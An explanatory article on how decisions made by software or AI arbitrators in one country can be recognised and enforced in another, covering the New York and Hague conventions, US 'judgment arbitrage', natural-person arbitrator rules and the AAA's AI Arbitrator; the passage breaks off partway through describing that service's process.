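# Jurisdictional Arbitrage in Automated Decision-Making: Enforcing Machine-Made Decisions Across Borders

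## How does a decision made in one country take effect in another?

Jurisdictional arbitrage means choosing where to carry out an activity so that a more lenient law governs it, while its effects fall elsewhere. Shipowners do this by registering vessels under a foreign flag, and gambling sites by taking bets worldwide from a small island that licenses them. In a newer version, a company or institution runs software that settles disputes, or makes decisions about people, in a country whose law permits it (the host state), then relies on the results in a country whose law might have forbidden the software. The enforcing state is the country whose courts are asked to enforce those results, usually the one where the losing party keeps its assets.

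Since 1958, states have signed treaties that require their courts to give effect to foreign decisions, mostly without reviewing whether those decisions were right. Each treaty lists a few grounds for refusal, always including the public policy exception, which lets a court refuse a foreign decision that offends the basic principles of its own legal order. Few court cases so far directly concern AI, so much of what lawyers write about automated decisions under these treaties is prediction from older cases.

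Jurisdictional arbitrage is broader than ordinary forum shopping, in which a litigant who already has a dispute picks the friendliest court that could hear it. Someone engaged in jurisdictional arbitrage sets up the decision-maker before any dispute exists, and wants leniency about how a decision may be made, not only a better chance of winning. This is not law-breaking in the usual sense, because the operator complies with the law of the host state, and the enforcing state's rules may not extend to conduct abroad. This distinction is less clear when the enforcing state claims that its rules do extend abroad, as the European Union does for some AI systems, because the same conduct is then lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

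### One dispute, from contract clause to bank account

Suppose a Kenyan grower sells €80,000 worth of roses to a wholesaler in Rotterdam. The contract sends any dispute to arbitration in Singapore. Arbitration is a private trial in which the parties agree to let one or more arbitrators decide the dispute and to be bound by the decision, called the arbitral award. The wholesaler says the roses arrived wilted and refuses to pay.

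Singapore is the seat, or legal home, of the arbitration, so Singapore law governs the procedure and Singapore's courts supervise it. Nobody has to travel there, and the arbitrator may sit in London and hear both sides by video. The grower files a claim, the wholesaler receives notice and answers, and the arbitrator awards the grower the full price with interest. The wholesaler now has three months to ask the High Court in Singapore to set the award aside. That court will look for serious defects in the process but will not reconsider what condition the roses were in.

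If the wholesaler still does not pay, the grower needs a state to enforce the binding award, because an arbitrator cannot seize property. The wholesaler's property is in Rotterdam, so the grower's lawyer applies to a Dutch court for exequatur, the court's permission to enforce. The application consists of the award and the arbitration agreement, or certified copies, with translations where necessary. If the court grants exequatur, a bailiff serves an attachment on the wholesaler's bank, the bank freezes the balance, and the money goes to the grower.

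Recognition is a court's acceptance that a foreign decision binds the parties, and enforcement is the use of state power to carry it out. A party may want only recognition. If the wholesaler had won and the grower had then sued over the same roses in a Dutch court, the wholesaler could have asked the judge to recognise the award and dismiss the case. Enforcement requires recognition, because a court cannot seize assets based on a decision it does not accept.

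If software replaced the arbitrator, the Dutch court would receive much the same documents, because the applicant has to supply the award and the arbitration agreement but need not explain how the decision was made. Judges who receive foreign court judgments have a similar problem. In *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* (2023), Kai Härmand, a judge at Harju County Court in Estonia, asks whether a judge in a recognition case has adequate tools for finding out what part AI played in the foreign judgment.

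### The routes and who has joined them

The outcome of the rose dispute could have taken effect abroad by other routes. If the contract had named the courts of Singapore, the grower would have won a court judgment instead of an arbitral award, and a different treaty would have applied. If a mediator had helped the two sides settle, a third treaty might have made the settlement enforceable abroad, but not in the Netherlands, which has not joined it. The main routes are listed below.

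| Route | What it carries | Who takes part | Grounds on which a court may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Convention (1958) | Foreign arbitral awards | 172 parties | Invalid agreement; no fair chance to be heard; tribunal exceeded its remit; wrong tribunal or procedure; award not binding or set aside; dispute unfit for arbitration; public policy |
| Hague Choice of Court Convention (2005) | Judgments of a court that the parties chose as the only one to hear their disputes; no consumer or employment contracts | 38 states and the EU | Void agreement; incapacity; inadequate notice of the claim; procedural fraud; conflicting judgment; public policy |
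| Hague Judgments Convention (2019) | Other civil and commercial judgments, if the case had one of a list of links with the court that gave them | 32 states and the EU | Inadequate notice; fraud; breach of an agreement to use another court; conflicting judgment; public policy |
| Singapore Convention on Mediation (2018) | Commercial settlements reached with a mediator's help | 22 states | Incapacity; void, altered or already performed settlement; unclear terms; serious misconduct or undisclosed bias of the mediator; subject unfit for mediation; public policy |
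| EU Regulation 1215/2012 | Civil and commercial judgments between member states, with no exequatur needed | 27 member states, Denmark by separate agreement | Inadequate notice to a defendant who did not appear; conflicting judgment; breach of certain jurisdiction rules, including those protecting consumers and employees; public policy |

The figure for the New York Convention comes from *Contracting States*, the membership list on the treaty's website, and matches the August 2026 status table of UNCITRAL (2026), the United Nations commission on international trade law. About two dozen UN members, including Libya, Namibia and Yemen, have not joined. UNCITRAL also keeps the list for the Singapore Convention, which China, India, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed but not ratified, so it does not yet bind them. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), the intergovernmental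 body behind both Hague treaties, lists 39 parties in its November 2025 status table for the *Convention of 30 June 2005 on Choice of Court Agreements*. HCCH lists 33 parties to the 2019 treaty, counting the EU as one.

An arbitral award made in Singapore can be enforced almost anywhere. A court judgment is enforceable by treaty in far fewer countries, since the United States has signed both Hague treaties but ratified neither, and China has signed only the 2005 one. Where neither treaty applies, enforcement depends on the domestic law of the country where the creditor presents the judgment, and sometimes on a treaty between two states. If the Kenyan grower had sued at home and won, Dutch domestic law would have determined the judgment's effect in Rotterdam, because Kenya is in neither Hague treaty.

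In the United States, no general treaty or federal statute governs foreign judgments, and the rules differ from state to state. Once a court in one state has recognised a foreign judgment, however, it becomes an American judgment, which courts in every other state must enforce even if their own law would have barred recognition of the original. A creditor can therefore get recognition in a lenient state and collect in a strict one. Gregory Shill named this tactic "judgment arbitrage" in *Ending Judgment Arbitrage* (2013). Shill, who had earlier represented Chevron against Ecuadorian plaintiffs, wanted Congress to let each state apply its own recognition law at the enforcement stage. The tactic is close to jurisdictional arbitrage as defined above, except that the creditor already has a decision and shops for a lenient rule on recognising it.

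The routes also differ in what they require before a court considers the grounds for refusal. Under the Hague Judgments Convention, the case must have had some connection with the court that decided it, for example because the defendant lived there, argued the merits there without objecting, or had to perform the contract there. A judgment from a host state with no tie to the defendant will often fail that test. An arbitral tribunal needs no such connection, because its authority comes from the parties' agreement, and they can put the seat in a country neither has visited. This gives anyone who wants to decide disputes in a lenient place and collect elsewhere a strong reason to arrange for arbitral awards instead of court judgments.

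Treaties protect individuals unevenly. The *Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements* (2005) excludes agreements involving consumers and employment contracts, and the Singapore Convention makes similar exclusions. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention does cover judgments in consumer and employment matters, as HSF Kramer noted in *Hague 2019 Judgments Convention comes into force in UK* (2025), but it accepts fewer links to the country that gave the judgment when the creditor pursues a consumer or an employee. Countries may exclude more, and Andorra has excluded all judgments against employees. The convention also leaves out defamation, insolvency, tax, intellectual property and arbitration, among other subjects, according to Mondaq's *The Hague Judgments Convention 2019 Enters into Force in the UK*.

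The New York Convention does not exclude consumer disputes. A state can make two reservations on joining. It may limit the treaty to awards from other member states, which excludes little now that 172 have joined. It may also limit the treaty to disputes that its own law regards as commercial, as China, India and the United States have done. The enforcing state then decides whether an unpaid phone bill or a dismissed worker's claim is "commercial". In countries without that reservation, protection for individuals must come from the rules on which disputes arbitrators may decide, or from the grounds for refusing enforcement.

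A treaty binds states, but in many countries judges can apply it only after domestic law incorporates it. The United Kingdom incorporated the 2019 treaty through *The Recognition and Enforcement of Judgments (2019 Hague Convention etc.) Regulations 2024*, which copied the treaty's text into a schedule to a 1982 statute.

### The seven grounds in Article V

The New York Convention matters most for what follows, and courts decide most contested cases under its Article V. According to UNCITRAL, its principal aim is that courts enforce foreign awards in the same way as domestic ones. It also obliges courts to send parties to arbitration when they have agreed to it, so the wholesaler could not have avoided the Singapore clause by suing first in Rotterdam.

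Article V therefore starts from enforcement and treats refusal as the exception. The losing party must prove one of five things:

- The arbitration agreement was invalid, or a party lacked the legal capacity to make it.
- The losing party did not get proper notice of the arbitrator's appointment or of the proceedings, or for some other reason could not present its case.
- The award decides matters that the parties never submitted to arbitration. A court may still enforce the part that stayed within bounds.
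- The make-up of the tribunal, or the procedure, departed from what the parties agreed or, if they agreed nothing on the point, from the law of the place of arbitration.
- The award is not yet binding, or a competent court, normally at the seat, has set it aside or suspended it.

A court may raise two further grounds itself, even if the losing party never mentions them:

- Under the enforcing state's own law, arbitration cannot settle this kind of dispute. Lawyers call this the question of arbitrability, and criminal guilt and divorce are common examples.
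- Recognising or enforcing the award would be contrary to the enforcing state's public policy.

Under the New York Convention, a party resisting an arbitral award must prove some grounds for refusing enforcement, while the judge can raise others, such as public policy, unprompted. The Singapore Convention divides the grounds for refusing to enforce mediated settlements in the same way. If a wholesaler suspects that software wrote an award in breach of a contract requiring a human arbitrator, the wholesaler has to prove it, often from a document that doesn't show how it was drafted. A judge who sees nothing odd in the papers has no reason to raise public policy.

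Article V does not include an arbitrator's mistake among the grounds for refusing enforcement. If the arbitrator misread the contract or believed the wrong witness, the Dutch court will still enforce the award, because it has no power to rehear the merits. Under Article V a court "may" refuse enforcement but does not have to, and courts have sometimes enforced an award even though one of the grounds applied. Courts have generally read the public policy ground narrowly.

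The 1958 New York Convention lists seven grounds on which a court may refuse to enforce a foreign arbitral award. None mentions software, but several could plausibly apply to an award that no human wrote. Scholars disagree about which, if any, would succeed.

### How much of the decision the software makes

How a decision takes effect in another country depends largely on what the software did. In a machine-made decision, software produces the outcome and no human judges the merits. In an AI-assisted decision, software researches or drafts, and a human judges the merits and signs. An arbitrator who reads the file, weighs the draft and adopts it has made an AI-assisted decision. If an arbitrator signs four hundred drafts in an afternoon, the decisions are machine-made despite the signatures, because no human judged the merits. Many cases fall between these two, and an outsider reading the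 finished award can seldom tell how far the arbitrator judged the merits.

Courts have faced this difficulty outside arbitration. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case against the German state of Hesse, with the credit agency SCHUFA as a joined party, the question was whether a credit score counts as such a decision when the lender, not the agency, rejects the customer. Härmand recounts that the Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, wanted a broad reading of "decision". The court agreed in December 2023, holding that the score itself qualifies if the lender draws strongly on it, even if a human makes the final decision.

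A default decision is one given because the defendant did not respond. It can come from a judge, a court clerk or a program. Default decisions need separate treatment because they are easy to automate. When nobody disputes the claim, there is little to weigh, and such claims are very common. Estonia has run a semi-automatic payment order procedure since 2006, and the European payment order gives creditors a standard form for uncontested claims across borders. Arbitration is formally stricter. Under UNCITRAL's model arbitration law, which many countries have enacted, a tribunal must still decide on the evidence before it when the respondent is silent.

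The Rotterdam wholesaler may have failed to respond because it had no defence, or because the notice went to an old email address. Most of the routes in the table therefore make inadequate notice a ground for refusal, and in default cases this is often the debtor's best argument.

### Decisions that never reach a court

Awards and judgments need a foreign court only when the loser will not pay and the winner does not control the loser's property. Many losers pay voluntarily, in part because they know exequatur is available. Many automated decisions never need a court. For example, a bank's model can refuse a loan, a payment company's software can close an account, and a marketplace can rule for a buyer and take the refund out of the seller's balance. The operator already controls the money or account, so the decision takes effect as soon as the software issues it, whatever country the servers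 are in.

If the marketplace had been holding the wholesaler's €80,000 in escrow, its software could have released the money to the grower in seconds, without an award, an exequatur or a Dutch judge. The public policy exception would never have come up, because nobody would have asked a court for anything. The wholesaler would then have had to sue, which would have meant finding a court with jurisdiction over the marketplace, getting past any arbitration clause in the terms of service, and showing that the marketplace had broken some rule. That may be worth doing for €80,000, but someone refused a small loan will rarely try it.

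## How could someone place a decision system abroad and bring its results home?

An operator that does not already hold the loser's money needs a court to collect it, and a court will enforce a decision made abroad only if several legal conditions are all met. Suppose a company leases coffee machines to thousands of cafés in a dozen countries, and some cafés stop paying each year. The company wants software to decide these claims because human arbitrators cost more than many of the debts, but several of the countries where the cafés trade require a human decision-maker.

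### From host state to bank account

The company needs a host state whose law lets software decide disputes, or at least does not forbid it. The courts there must also let the awards stand, since a court elsewhere may refuse to enforce an award that a court at the seat has set aside. The host state can therefore end the arrangement with a new statute or a single adverse ruling. The company could move its servers within days, but its existing leases name the old seat, and it would normally need each café's consent to change them.

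Next it has to bind the cafés with a clause in the lease. An arbitration tribunal gets its power from that clause, so if the clause is invalid, every later step fails. A clause also helps a creditor who wants a court judgment. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 6.40A.040 Personal jurisdiction*, a court in that state may not refuse a foreign judgment for lack of authority over the defendant if the defendant agreed beforehand to submit to the foreign court. A café owner in Seattle who signed the lease without reading it has probably given up that objection. But an owner with bargaining power can have the clause removed, a judge can find it invalid, and a legislature can ban such clauses for groups it wants to protect. If the lease mentions only "an arbitrator", a café can also argue that a decision by software departed from the agreed procedure.

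When a café stops paying, the company has to run the system as the lease and the host state's law require and give the café proper notice. Otherwise, the café will have a defence. The company's own government can also fine it for using a banned system, even if the decisions are valid in the host state, and the EU AI Act applies to some systems abroad whose output people use in the EU.

The result must then count as an award or a judgment in the enforcing state. Yanbai Andrea Wang (2026), in *Foreign Judgments in U.S. Courts*, studied 65 American cases involving a Chinese judgment between January 2013 and June 2023. American judges doubted that a Chinese court's mediation statement was a "judgment", and they might have the same doubt about a document produced by software. The company can sometimes choose between an award and a judgment. If the winner of a foreign arbitration has a court there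 convert the award into a judgment, American state law on foreign judgments applies, according to ALFA International's *December 2025 Newsbyte* (2025). The same decision then faces different grounds for refusal.

Finally, the company needs a state where the café has assets to seize. American courts usually require little more. In Wang's cases, the requests to collect money came mainly from Chinese citizens pursuing other Chinese citizens who had put assets, often real estate, in the United States. The disputes could have almost no connection with the country. Few requests reached a ruling on the merits, because creditors had trouble serving debtors and courts often gave default judgments, but those that did tended to succeed.

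A debtor can defeat the last step, enforcement, by having no assets in the country where the company seeks it or by contesting it. A café owner who ignored the arbitration may well ignore the enforcement proceedings too, leaving the company's documents unchallenged.

### How governments and companies respond to each other

Whether a company moves a decision system abroad depends partly on how it expects governments to respond. In the 2025 article *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model the problem as a game in three steps. First, a government regulates conduct inside its own borders. Companies then either comply or evade the rules by moving the activity to a country with lighter ones, while still hoping to supply customers in the first country. Finally, the government can tolerate the evasion or extend its law to conduct abroad. Repeated rounds lead to one of four outcomes: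 no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or companies leaving the market.

Evasion is harder for physical goods than for digital services, because customs officers can stop a car at a port but can't easily stop a website. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it successfully defended the copying as fair use. Europeans could use the service, but Google avoided copyright liability in the EU because the copying had not happened there.

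Governments sometimes respond by extending their laws beyond their borders. The United States and the EU apply competition law to cartels formed abroad if they raise prices at home. In 2018, after a court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails held in Europe, the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it.

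Lancieri and colleagues then consider how companies can influence the host state. A company that saves money by moving can share some of the savings with its new host through jobs and investment, which gives that state a reason to keep its rules light while other countries bear the costs. In their example, Ireland's low taxes and light regulation attracted technology firms and prompted Luxembourg and the Netherlands to match the incentives.

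Unlike Google, which could show Europeans its books without a European court, the leasing company cannot collect without the help of judges in the enforcing state. That state can block the decision by having its own courts refuse to enforce it, which is much easier than policing servers abroad.

### Should courts honour the choice of a lenient law?

The American law professors Erin O'Hara and Larry Ribstein described a "law market" in which governments supply laws and people pick the ones that suit them. Vanderbilt Law School's *New book by Erin O'Hara & Larry Ribstein* gives their example of a Virginia shipping company that might incorporate in Delaware, register its ships in the Cook Islands, keep its money in the Cayman Islands and send customer disputes to the United Kingdom. O'Hara conceded that the market limits any one government's power to protect people from harm, but thought it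 could also produce better laws.

A state that hosted decision systems would gain fees and jobs, while people elsewhere would bear most of the harm from bad decisions. It would therefore have little reason to set strict standards, except that its service would be worthless if foreign courts stopped enforcing the results.

O'Hara and Ribstein mostly wanted courts to honour the parties' choice of law. Their working paper (O'Hara and Ribstein 2000) argued for clear rules that let people find out cheaply, before they act, which law will apply. It also argued that a state with an objection should put it in a statute instead of leaving judges to weigh state interests in each case. According to the blog Conflict of Laws, Ribstein later called for a federal law requiring states to respect choice-of-law clauses except where they had passed explicit legislation against them.

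In *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage* (2014), Annelise Riles, then a law professor at Cornell, wrote about banks that record trades offshore to escape financial rules. The usual remedy is harmonisation, getting every country to adopt the same rules, but Riles thought this was slow and prone to create new gaps. Riles instead wanted judges to weigh which country's law should govern a dispute, using the body of rules known as conflict of laws.

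Riles imagines that Kazakhstan adopts the most lenient financial rules in the world. A New York bank probably wouldn't move its headquarters and staff there to benefit, but it probably would have a trader in New York book the deal through a small Kazakh office. Whether that office is enough for the bank to benefit from the Kazakh rules depends on the conflict-of-laws rules of the court that hears any later dispute, not on Kazakh law. That court can therefore make arbitrage more expensive without any country changing its financial rules.

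In practice, this would mean that courts defer less readily to the parties' choice of law when outsiders bear the losses, and decide which law applies issue by issue. A court hearing the coffee machine dispute might apply the host state's law to whether the café owed rent, but its own law to whether software may decide that question.

One objection is that nobody could predict how a judge would balance the interests of two countries. Riles replies that financiers can easily foresee when a country has a strong interest. The insurer AIG's trading in London left American taxpayers exposed to $182 billion in 2008, so it was no surprise that the United States wanted a say. This reply works well for AIG but is weaker for an ordinary lease, where neither side can guess how the judge would weigh the two countries' interests.

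The New York Convention also gives judges less freedom than financial law does to look behind the parties' choice of seat. A thin connection with the seat is not among its seven grounds for refusing enforcement, so a judge would have to fit the objection under one of them, probably public policy. Judges have more freedom with foreign judgments that no treaty covers.

### When the foreign route pays

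Shill starts from the assumption that a claimant who can choose between courts will pick the one with the highest expected value after costs. Adding the risk that a court refuses enforcement gives a simple formula for what a claim is worth on a given route:

(1 − p) · w · V − c

Here V is the size of the claim, w the chance of winning, p the chance that the enforcing court refuses the decision, and c the cost, including enforcement. The foreign route is worth taking when this sum is larger than the same sum for the home court. When a creditor enforces a judgment in the country that issued it, p is close to zero.

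In this example, which uses invented numbers, a café owes the company €2,000. In the café's home court the company wins 90% of its cases and spends €600 on each, so a claim is worth 0.9 × €2,000 − €600 = €1,200. The foreign software decides for the company in 98% of cases and costs €200 per case, but the enforcing court refuses one decision in five. A claim sent abroad is worth 0.8 × 0.98 × €2,000 − €200 = €1,368. Even with those refusals, the company gains €168 per case, or €840,000 over five thousand cases.

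The chance of refusal at which the two routes are equally good is

p* = (1 − w₁/w₂) + (c₁ − c₂) / (w₂ · V)

where w₁ and c₁ belong to the home court and w₂ and c₂ to the foreign route. The first part is the advantage of winning more often, and the second is the saving in costs relative to the size of the claim. In the café example p* is about 29%. Now suppose the claim is €200,000, and costs are €20,000 at home and €10,000 abroad. The value of p* falls to about 13%, because the saving is now small relative to the sum at risk. The same one-in-five chance of refusal that the company could shrug off on small debts would make the foreign route a mistake on the large one. On these assumptions the strategy suits people with many small claims, and a state needs a higher refusal rate to deter them.

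The formula leaves out the many debtors who pay before anyone goes to court. It also leaves out the company's possible option to sue at home after a refusal, which makes the foreign route even more attractive. In the café example, a second attempt worth €1,200 in one case out of five adds €240 on average. But a regulator's fine or a reputation for unfair dealing, which the formula also omits, could cost the company far more than it saves.

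The value of p depends on where the debtor keeps its property. Suppose the debtor is a café chain that owes €2,000 and has enough money in each of three states to pay the debt.

| Where the company applies | Chance of refusal | Expected value of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 60% | €584 |
| State B | 40% | €976 |
| State C | 5% | €1,662 |
| Home court, for comparison | 0% | €1,200 |

The company will apply in State C. If State A bans machine-made decisions outright, raising its refusal rate from 60% to 100%, the company's plans don't change. So the p that matters is the lowest refusal rate among the states where the debtor has enough assets. The company's overall chance of being refused can be lower still, because a refusal in one state does not normally stop it from trying another, though each attempt costs money. If the debtor's assets in State C cover only part of the debt, the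 company collects that part and faces the stricter courts for the rest.

If a café's only bank account is in Lyon, its creditor has to deal with French courts, so French law alone sets p. One state can protect a person whose property is all at home much better than it can protect a company with accounts around the world.

### Recognise in one American state, collect in another

In the United States, a creditor can have a foreign judgment recognised in a lenient state even when the debtor's money is in another, a practice Shill described as judgment arbitrage. The creditor can then usually file the resulting American judgment with a court clerk in the state where the money is, under a uniform act that 47 states had adopted by 2013. The debtor cannot resist enforcement by showing that the first court got the law wrong.

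The choice of state matters because recognition law varies. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*, updated in May 2026, counts 29 states and the District of Columbia under a uniform act of 2005, nine under an older act of 1962, and twelve that rely on judge-made law. Both acts let a court refuse a judgment for inadequate notice, fraud or conflict with public policy, and require refusal if the foreign legal system as a whole lacks impartial courts or fair procedures. Only the 2005 act also lets a court refuse a judgment because the particular case was unfair or because the court's integrity in that case is in substantial doubt.

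That difference could matter for software, because a faulty decision system in a country with generally fair courts would pass a test of only the legal system as a whole. A creditor with a judgment from such a system would probably look first at the nine states that kept the 1962 act.

American courts disagree about whether they must enforce another state's judgment recognising a foreign one. Shill wrote in 2013 that they must, but a Texas court had already held otherwise in 1998. The clearest test came from a judgment of more than $25 million that Standard Chartered Bank won in Bahrain against a Saudi partnership. New York recognised it, and the bank then tried to enforce the New York judgment elsewhere. In 2014 a Pennsylvania appeals court ruled that the Constitution's Full Faith and Credit Clause, under which states must honour one another's judgments, covered it like any other New York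 judgment. Two weeks later the highest court of the District of Columbia ruled that the clause did not cover it, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Foreign-Country Judgments and Full Faith and Credit*. The court reasoned that New York had merely accepted a foreign decision, and that giving this nationwide effect would encourage creditors to seek out the state with the laxest rules.

The Pennsylvania ruling is weaker support for judgment arbitrage than it looks. As Letters Blogatory (2014) pointed out, Pennsylvania's law on foreign judgments did not differ materially from New York's, so the bank gained nothing by going to New York first. Only the District of Columbia court faced a real difference in law, because the District had the stricter 2005 act.

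The few other decisions are also split, with a Delaware court on Pennsylvania's side. In 2018 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries of the law influence judges, said that a state need not treat another state's recognition of a foreign judgment as conclusive. It reasoned that New York decides only whether a judgment deserves recognition under New York law, which doesn't settle the question for Pennsylvania. Wang goes further and proposes that American law stop applying full faith and credit to foreign judgments altogether. New York replaced the 1962 act in 2021, which removed the most obvious lenient choice.

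In April 2026 Washington's highest court made it harder to begin the process in a convenient state. SpiceJet, an Indian airline, had fallen behind on the lease of two Boeing 737s. Their Irish owner won $12 million in England and applied for recognition in Washington. The court held that Washington courts may recognise a foreign judgment only if the debtor has property in the state or is otherwise subject to its courts' authority. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Washington Supreme Court Requires In-State Property for Recognition of Foreign Judgments* describes this as the first ruling on the question by a state's highest court. In *Alterna Aircraft V B Ltd. v. SpiceJet Ltd* (2026), the court contrasted foreign judgments with those from other American states, which agreed to recognise each other's judgments as part of the country's founding.

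Judgment arbitrage therefore still works where courts follow Pennsylvania, if a lenient state will hear the creditor's case. Where courts follow the District of Columbia, the state where the money is held sets its own p. Most states have not ruled on the question. The dispute mainly affects court judgments, because federal law governs the enforcement of foreign arbitral awards nationwide unless the winner has turned the award into a judgment abroad.

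### Who gains, and what has happened so far

Creditors with thousands of similar claims have the most to gain, because small savings on each case add up. Platforms are also well placed, because they write the contract clause and often hold the money. Arbitral institutions would earn fees on claims that are now too small to arbitrate, and the host state would share in the business. Some debtors might benefit too. For example, a café with a broken machine could afford to bring a claim that no lawyer would take.

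Uncertainty about enforcement can benefit the people who fund lawsuits. Shill's example is the Ecuadorian suit, partly financed by outside investors, against the oil company Chevron. The funding contract put the 47 named plaintiffs behind eight tiers of funders, lawyers and advisers for any money recovered. Stricter recognition rules make cases longer and more expensive, and Shill expected them to shift still more of the winnings from claimants to funders.

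Technology companies do engage in jurisdictional arbitrage, but the documented cases, such as Google Books, don't involve automated decisions brought before foreign courts. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) describes another case, in which Facebook changed its terms and conditions to reduce the exposure of its users' data to European privacy law. Like the leasing company, Facebook used a clause in a standard contract, but no court had to enforce anything. Some private tribunals, such as the Dutch online arbitration body e-Court, have decided debt cases in bulk, but e-Court sought enforcement in the Netherlands.

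Most of the literature on AI is prediction. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) classifies ways firms might reduce their burden under the EU AI Act while staying close to the line between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion. Lancieri and colleagues expect some companies to train models outside the EU, because it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training elsewhere. In a 2025 summary of their work, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold added that American deregulation may encourage companies to move operations to the United States. These predictions concern how companies build and sell AI, with little on how its decisions are enforced.

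The same authors think evasion is relatively rare even among digital firms, partly because companies know that governments can respond. There seems to be no reported case of a company obtaining a machine-made decision in a chosen host state and enforcing it by seizing assets in another country.

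## Which countries and institutions let software decide disputes?

Almost no statute mentions software as an arbitrator, so whether a company can use it as one in a given state depends mostly on older provisions about who can serve. Legislatures wrote these provisions with people and organisations in mind, but some also happen to exclude software.

### Must the arbitrator be a human being?

Dutch law appears to require human arbitrators. Article 1023 of the *Dutch Arbitration Act*, in the Netherlands Arbitration Institute's English text, reads: "Any natural person of legal capacity may be appointed as arbitrator." A "natural person" is a human being, as opposed to a legal person such as a company. The article doesn't say that only natural persons may be appointed, but the term would add nothing if the parties could also appoint a company or a program.

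Spain, Portugal and Scotland have similar rules, and France has one for domestic cases. The arbitration statutes of England and the United States have no such rule, and neither does UNCITRAL's model law, which Singapore, India and dozens of other countries have based their own laws on.

| Law | Date | Decisive words | Must the arbitrator be human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Article 1023 | Text in force since 2015 | "Any natural person of legal capacity" | Yes |
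| Spain, Arbitration Act, Article 13 | 2003 | "Natural persons" with full civil rights | Yes |
| Scotland, Scottish Arbitration Rules, rule 3 | 2010 | "Only an individual may act as an arbitrator" | Yes |
| Portugal, Voluntary Arbitration Law, Article 9 | 2011 | "Natural persons" with full legal capacity | Yes |
| France, Code of Civil Procedure, Article 1450 | 2011 | Only a "natural person" with full exercise of their rights | In domestic cases |
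| England, Arbitration Act, section 26 | 1996 | The arbitrator's authority "is personal and ceases on his death" | Not expressly |
| UNCITRAL Model Law, Article 11 | 1985, amended 2006 | "No person shall be precluded by reason of his nationality" | Not expressly |
| United States, Federal Arbitration Act, section 5 | 1925 | If the contract sets a method of naming the arbitrator, "such method shall be followed" | Not expressly |

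Article 1450 of the French code also provides that an organisation named as arbitrator may only administer the arbitration, and that humans must decide it. The drafters were probably worried about a trade association giving rulings for which no identifiable person was responsible, which is also a common complaint about software.

France treats an arbitration as international when it involves the interests of international trade. Article 1450, which requires a human arbitrator, is not among the domestic provisions that Article 1506 extends to international cases. On the wording alone, a firm in Lyon and a buyer in Milan could therefore appoint software, though two firms in Lyon with a domestic dispute could not. However, the articles that do carry over assume an arbitrator who accepts the appointment and discloses conflicts of interest, and a French judge could conclude that only a person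 can do that.

It is similarly unclear whether software can serve as an arbitrator under any statute without an express rule. Under the Model Law, a person approached about an appointment must disclose anything that might cast doubt on their impartiality, and the arbitrator must sign the award. A Singapore judge might infer from these rules that the drafters assumed a human arbitrator, or might decide that the parties' freedom to design their own procedure lets them choose software. English law is less open to software arbitrators because its provision on the arbitrator's death is hard to apply to a program. Parliament left that provision unchanged when it amended the statute in 2025.

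These rules apply only to arbitrations seated in the country concerned. Article 1023 is in the part of the Dutch statute that covers arbitration in the Netherlands, so it would not have applied to the rose dispute, which was seated in Singapore. The New York Convention, rather than Article 1023, governs whether a Dutch court would enforce an award written by software in Singapore.

A natural-person rule also controls who can serve as arbitrator but not how that person reaches a decision. An operator in Amsterdam could appoint a human who signs whatever the software drafts, and the award would carry a lawful signature even though software made the decision. The losing party would still have an argument under Article 1036, which bars a tribunal from deciding against a party on information the party had no adequate chance to comment on. A software analysis that only the arbitrator saw might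 well count as such information.

### The argument that American law already allows it

*Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration* (2024), by Michael Broyde and Yiyang Mei of Emory University, argues for AI arbitrators under existing law. Broyde and Mei reason that an arbitrator's power comes from the parties' contract, which the Federal Arbitration Act directs courts to enforce, so the parties may choose their own standard of fairness, even one below what a court would have to provide. In their view, if informed adults on both sides agree to use an AI system, outsiders have no good reason to stop them, and it doesn't matter whether the system is a person or can be held liable. They think the argument is at least as strong for arbitration between unions and employers, because federal courts examine those agreements even less closely.

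In some experiments, software did better alone than with human help. In one, 480 people recruited online tried to spot fake reviews. Humans alone were right 54.6% of the time, the software alone 86.3%, and humans working with the software 74%. A separate study found a smaller gap, with 75% for the software and 73% for the combination. If arbitration worked the same way, requiring a human to approve each award would make the awards less accurate. But the researchers could score every answer because each review was either fake or genuine, while arbitrators often decide questions with no answer key, such as whether a builder's delay was reasonable. Arbitrators are also chosen for expertise that people recruited online lack.

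The strongest argument against enforcing software decisions under the Federal Arbitration Act is that the Act protects arbitration, not every private method of settling a dispute, and a court has to decide whether a software process qualifies. The Act, passed in 1925, lets courts set aside awards for misconduct and for "evident partiality or corruption in the arbitrators," which suggests that Congress had human arbitrators in mind. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a ticket seller's novel scheme for deciding customers' claims in batches. As a second ground, it held that the Act did not protect the scheme because it was unlike the arbitration Congress knew in 1925. A process with no human decision-maker is arguably even less like that arbitration.

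Defenders of AI arbitrators could answer that judges have applied the 1925 Federal Arbitration Act to many newer practices, such as online hearings, and that courts could assess partiality by examining the operator who built and trained the system. Consent is harder for them to defend. A company whose lawyers negotiated a clause naming the software looks like an informed party, but a café owner who signed a standard lease does not. No American court seems to have ruled on whether software can be an arbitrator.

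### How the AAA's AI Arbitrator works

The best-known service in this field, the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, keeps a human in charge. The AAA is a non-profit that administers arbitrations in the United States and, through its international division, the ICDR, in other countries. In November 2025 it opened the AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that could be decided on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). According to Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), no major arbitral institution had previously used AI to generate awards.

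The software learned from more than 1,500 past construction awards, and experts then labelled examples to refine it. Law360 (2025) puts the figure at about 1,400 cases, all decided on documents. Restricting the tool to such cases avoids the problem of judging whether a witness is telling the truth. The process on the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page runs as follows:

1. Both parties agree to use the tool, either in their contract or after the dispute arises. If either declines, the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration.
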